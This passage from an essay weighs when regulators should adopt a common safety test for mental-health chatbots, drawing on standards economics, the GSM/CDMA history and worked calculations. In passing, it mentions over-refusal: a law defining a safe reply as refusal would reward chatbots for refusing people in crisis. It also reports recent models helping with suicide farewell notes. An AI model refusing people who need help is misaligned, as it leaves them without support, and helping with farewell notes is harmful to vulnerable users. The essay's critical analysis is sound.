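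The first user chooses A because it is worth 10 and B is worth only 4. Each choice of A makes it slightly better for the next user, so everyone else chooses it too. If the values rise evenly, 100 users get a total value of 1,495 from A, when they would have got 1,885 from B.

Liebowitz and Margolis replied that B's owner could pay people to try it and make the money back later. In this example, paying the first 20 users a total of only 63 would make B as attractive to them as A, and the switch would eventually add 390 in value. But a free safety benchmark has no owner who can charge for it later, so a government or charity would probably have to pay. The funder would also have to know in advance that B would turn out better, which Puffert considers the main difficulty with many new products.

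Users may fail to switch even after a better standard exists. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that firms can get stuck with an old standard when each is unsure what the others want, but not when they all want the same thing and know it.

Suppose two insurers use an old crisis test that is worth 10 to each. A new test would be worth 12 to each if both used it, but only 3 to an insurer that used it alone. An insurer left alone with the old test would get 5. If the first insurer knows that the other prefers the new test, it can switch and expect the other to follow. Otherwise, switching is worthwhile only if the chance *p* that the other will follow is above 78% (12*p* + 3(1 − *p*) > 10). If each thinks the chance is 70%, both stay with the old test, although both would prefer the new one.

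Two insurers could agree over the phone to replace an old test. Agreement would be much harder among dozens of companies, especially if some of them did unusually well on that test and wanted to keep it.

### How one standard can discourage improvement

A single standard may also give people less reason to develop a better one. *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* (Cabral and Salant, 2009) models two firms deciding how much to spend on improving a technology. If they share a standard, both benefit from any improvement, so each is tempted to let the other pay for it. With separate standards, a firm that succeeds first can get better terms when the two later agree on a common one.

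Suppose an improvement is worth 0.5 in today's money to each firm under a shared standard, and 0.6 to a firm that succeeds alone under separate standards. By Cabral and Salant's formulas, each firm would then spend enough to have a 33% chance of success with a shared standard (0.5/1.5) and a 40% chance with separate ones (0.6/1.5). The chance that at least one firm succeeds would be 56% with a shared standard and 64% with separate ones.

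The argument supports only temporary competition, because in this model the firms agree on a common standard as soon as one of them has made the improvement. It also holds only if separate standards do little harm in the meantime. That may not be true of safety benchmarks, since buyers who can't compare products may choose a dangerous one. A common standard may also discourage improvement less among benchmark builders than among firms, because builders want recognition more than profit, and a group that improved a common test could still get credit or a grant for it.

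### Europe's GSM and America's competing standards

Mobile phones provided a real-world test of early standardization. The first generation of mobile networks used one standard in the United States and several, often incompatible, standards in Europe. For the second generation, Europe required all networks to use GSM, while American operators could choose among four standards, including GSM.

Europe's choice had benefits at first. *Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) reports that more than a million Europeans were using GSM by the end of 1993. The US government did not finish its first auction of licences for the new digital services until March 1995, by which time every European country had a GSM operator. *International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks* (Bach, 2000) adds that GSM gave European manufacturers a market large enough to make them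 world leaders.

Cabral and Kretschmer report in *Standards battles and public policy* that mobile phones at first spread faster in Europe and worked better abroad, but that these advantages for users later largely disappeared. Meanwhile, the open American market had given companies a chance to prove a newer technology, CDMA. It could usually carry more calls than GSM in the same range of frequencies, and both main third-generation standards built on it.

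Europe got the early benefits of GSM and then used CDMA's ideas as well, so the outcome was not clearly a victory for the American policy. Europe could use those ideas because other countries had kept experimenting. Similarly, an AI regulator could require a single test with less risk if researchers elsewhere were still developing others.

Europe took a greater risk in its next decision, in 1999, when its standards body approved WCDMA, its own version of CDMA for third-generation phones, before the technology was available. No operator in the European Union met the end-of-2002 deadline. By January 2003, the rival CDMA2000 had almost 32 million subscribers worldwide, while WCDMA had 160,000. Gandal and colleagues warned that the policy could prove very costly. However, early figures can make a standard look like a failure as well as a success. Most European networks had not yet opened, and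 WCDMA later became the more widely used of the two.

Europe and the United States also differed in population density, when they released frequencies and who paid for calls, which further weakens the comparison. Gandal and colleagues left open which policy had worked better. The Innovation and Research Caucus's *Standards and Innovation* (2025) concludes from a wider review that the effect of standards depends on the industry, the stability of the market and how people set the standard.

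Incompatible mobile phone standards caused ordinary users little trouble unless they travelled, because the networks connected to each other. An American with a CDMA phone could call someone with a GSM phone. AI safety tests have no such connection, so a buyer can't convert a VERA-MH grid into a MentalHealthBench score. Competition between tests would cause buyers less trouble if researchers linked the scores or ran all the tests on the same chatbots.

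Cabral and Kretschmer also modelled when a government should intervene. In their model, a government that cares mainly about current users should support the leading standard immediately. One that cares mainly about future users should wait, and should even help the standard that is behind, because an early lead may be due to chance. This suggests that regulators can choose test conversations quickly, since these may last only a year or two, but should take more care over a legal definition of a safe reply, which could last for decades.

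### When early adoption is worth the risk

As an invented example, suppose a common crisis test would save a country's companies, hospitals and insurers $2 million a year. The test has a 30% chance of missing an important harm that a mixture of tests would have caught, which would cost $10 million a year until the country replaced the test. Waiting two years for better evidence would halve that chance to 15%.

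Over ten years, the expected benefit in millions of dollars is 20 − 3*T* if the country adopts the test now and 16 − 1.5*T* if it waits. *T* is the number of years it would take to discover the fault and replace the test.

| Years to replace a faulty test | Adopt now | Wait two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17 million | $14.5 million |
| 3 | $11 million | $11.5 million |
| 5 | $5 million | $8.5 million |
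| 8 | −$4 million | $4 million |

Adopting a common test now is better than waiting only if the country can replace a faulty test within about 2.7 years. If replacement takes eight years, adopting now is worse than never choosing a common test.

The answer changes if the common test also protects people in the meantime. Suppose it helps a regulator remove dangerous chatbots and prevents another $2 million of harm a year. The benefits become 40 − 3*T* and 32 − 1.5*T*, and adopting now is better if replacement takes less than about 5.3 years. Money is a crude measure of harm to people in crisis, but the same reasoning works with any common unit. Nobody knows these probabilities well, but a government has some control over *T* because it can decide in advance how to replace the test.

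### Why AI tests age quickly

AI tests probably go out of date faster than depression questionnaires. Many become saturated, and people often keep using them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, examined 158 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models. They scored each benchmark on how well it separates models, how much room for improvement remains and how many capable models have reported results. AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, scored only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 for remaining room, but developers still reported results on it for 61 of the models.

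This index suits tests of ability better than tests of safety. If every chatbot passed a basic suicide-risk test, the test would do badly on two of the index's three measures, even though the result would be good news. Zhu and colleagues suggest using saturated tests as basic checks, which would work well here. A regulator could still require chatbots to pass the old test, in case a new model gets worse, but stop treating a high score as evidence that one chatbot is safer than another.

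A test can also become outdated even if scores don't reach the maximum. Companies withdraw the models used to grade answers, as happened with MentalChat16K, and developers can train their chatbots to do well on a known test, much as database companies tuned their products to benchmarks.

Failures can also move to situations the test doesn't cover. A government that wrote a test in 2024 might reasonably have focused on open encouragement of suicide. Recent models would almost always pass that test, yet Transluce found that a few still helped with farewell notes. A company could follow the law and have no legal reason to look for the newer problem.

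### What waiting costs

Delaying standardization also has drawbacks, such as duplicated work, that are easy to overlook because no single decision causes them. MentalHealthBench, Transluce's evaluation and CounselBench each needed their own clinicians. Some of this work addressed different questions, but clinicians who write another version of the same crisis rubric could instead look for mistakes in an existing one or treat patients.

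Having several competing tests also lets companies report results selectively. Suppose a mediocre chatbot has a 30% chance of doing well on any one safety test. If its maker runs five independent tests and publishes only the best result, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that the published result will be good. Real tests aren't fully independent, so the effect would be smaller, but a buyer still couldn't tell whether a good result was due to safety or luck. With one compulsory test, the company would have to publish the result even if it was bad.

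The reports that Zhu and colleagues collected show that companies' choices of benchmarks overlap little. They began with 416 sets of test questions and ended with 158 benchmarks, partly because they excluded any with results from fewer than three models. Buyers can't compare products with even an excellent benchmark if only one or two developers use it.

Without a common test, governments also have trouble enforcing the law. If a regulator in California decided that an app missed too many suicidal users, the company could use another method to get a better figure, and SB 243 would give the regulator little basis for preferring its own figure. A flawed official test would at least let the regulator act against the worst products. Users would benefit immediately, while a better test in three years would come too late for some of them.

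Waiting can also make it harder to agree. Each group collects scores, builds software and trains clinicians for its own test, so it has more to lose if another group's test becomes the standard. The long dominance of the Hamilton scale in depression research suggests that a field can also adopt a standard without deciding to while it waits. Users would then be locked into a test without anyone having checked whether it deserved to be the standard.

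### How to keep a standard replaceable

Regulators and consortia can reduce these risks in several ways, each of which solves a different problem:

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered versions | Corrections and changes of judge | Users who stay with an old version |
| Expiry dates | Users who each wait for others to switch | A missing replacement |
| Hidden test items | Training on the exact questions | New kinds of failure |
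| Shared definitions before a shared test | Confusing metric names | Judges who mark more or less strictly |

A version number should cover the judge and the rubric as well as the questions. When the builders release a new version, they should run both versions on the same chatbots for a while and publish a conversion table. If every chatbot scores about eight points lower on the new version, for instance, a company with a similar drop need not conclude that its product became more dangerous. Builders should also keep the chatbots' replies so that a new judge can mark old replies as well as new ones. Wellcome's rule about reporting every answer similarly lets later researchers recalculate the results using methods nobody had thought of at the time.

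An expiry date deals with the problem Farrell and Saloner described. The two insurers stay with the old test because neither wants to switch alone. If a regulator stops accepting results from the old test after a set date, both can switch together. In the invented calculation, replacing a faulty test within two years would make early adoption slightly better than waiting, even without the extra protection for users.

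But an expiry date only works if somebody pays for the replacement, and most medical benchmarks in the MedCheck audit had no clear plan even for maintenance. If a test expired before a new one was ready, companies would have no official test, or the regulator would keep extending the old one. It would be safer to begin a review a year before the expiry date and let the regulator renew the test once, if it publishes its reasons. Similarly, Patalay and Fried's "speed bumps" would give people time to check a measure's effects before its use spreads.

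Hidden test items, like those in AILuminate, make it harder to train for the test, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. A testing body could partly solve this by replacing some items every year. If it had 1,000 hidden conversations, it could retire 250 each year and publish them for critics to inspect. Their replacements could cover failures that researchers had discovered since the last test. The other 750 would stay in the next year's test and be used to link the two years' scores, just as shared questions are used to link depression scales.

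Agreeing on definitions first requires few resources and is less risky than choosing a whole test, because groups can still try different situations and scoring methods. But groups can also get stuck with a bad definition, which may last longer than any set of questions. If a law had defined a safe reply as a refusal, every test that followed it would have rewarded chatbots for refusing to help people in a crisis. It seems safer to settle early on narrow definitions of things a reader can check, such as whether the chatbot gave a crisis number that works in the user's country, than on broad ones such as "empathy".

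Patalay and Fried's main recommendation was to approve a wider set of measures instead of one. In psychiatry, extra questionnaires tire patients and take up limited survey space. Krause, Szatmari and colleagues (2021) add that a common measure must be affordable to be widely used. Simulated users don't get tired, and a second test as cheap as VERA-MH would add little to a company's costs. A regulator could therefore require two crisis tests from different groups and investigate any chatbot that passed one and failed the other.
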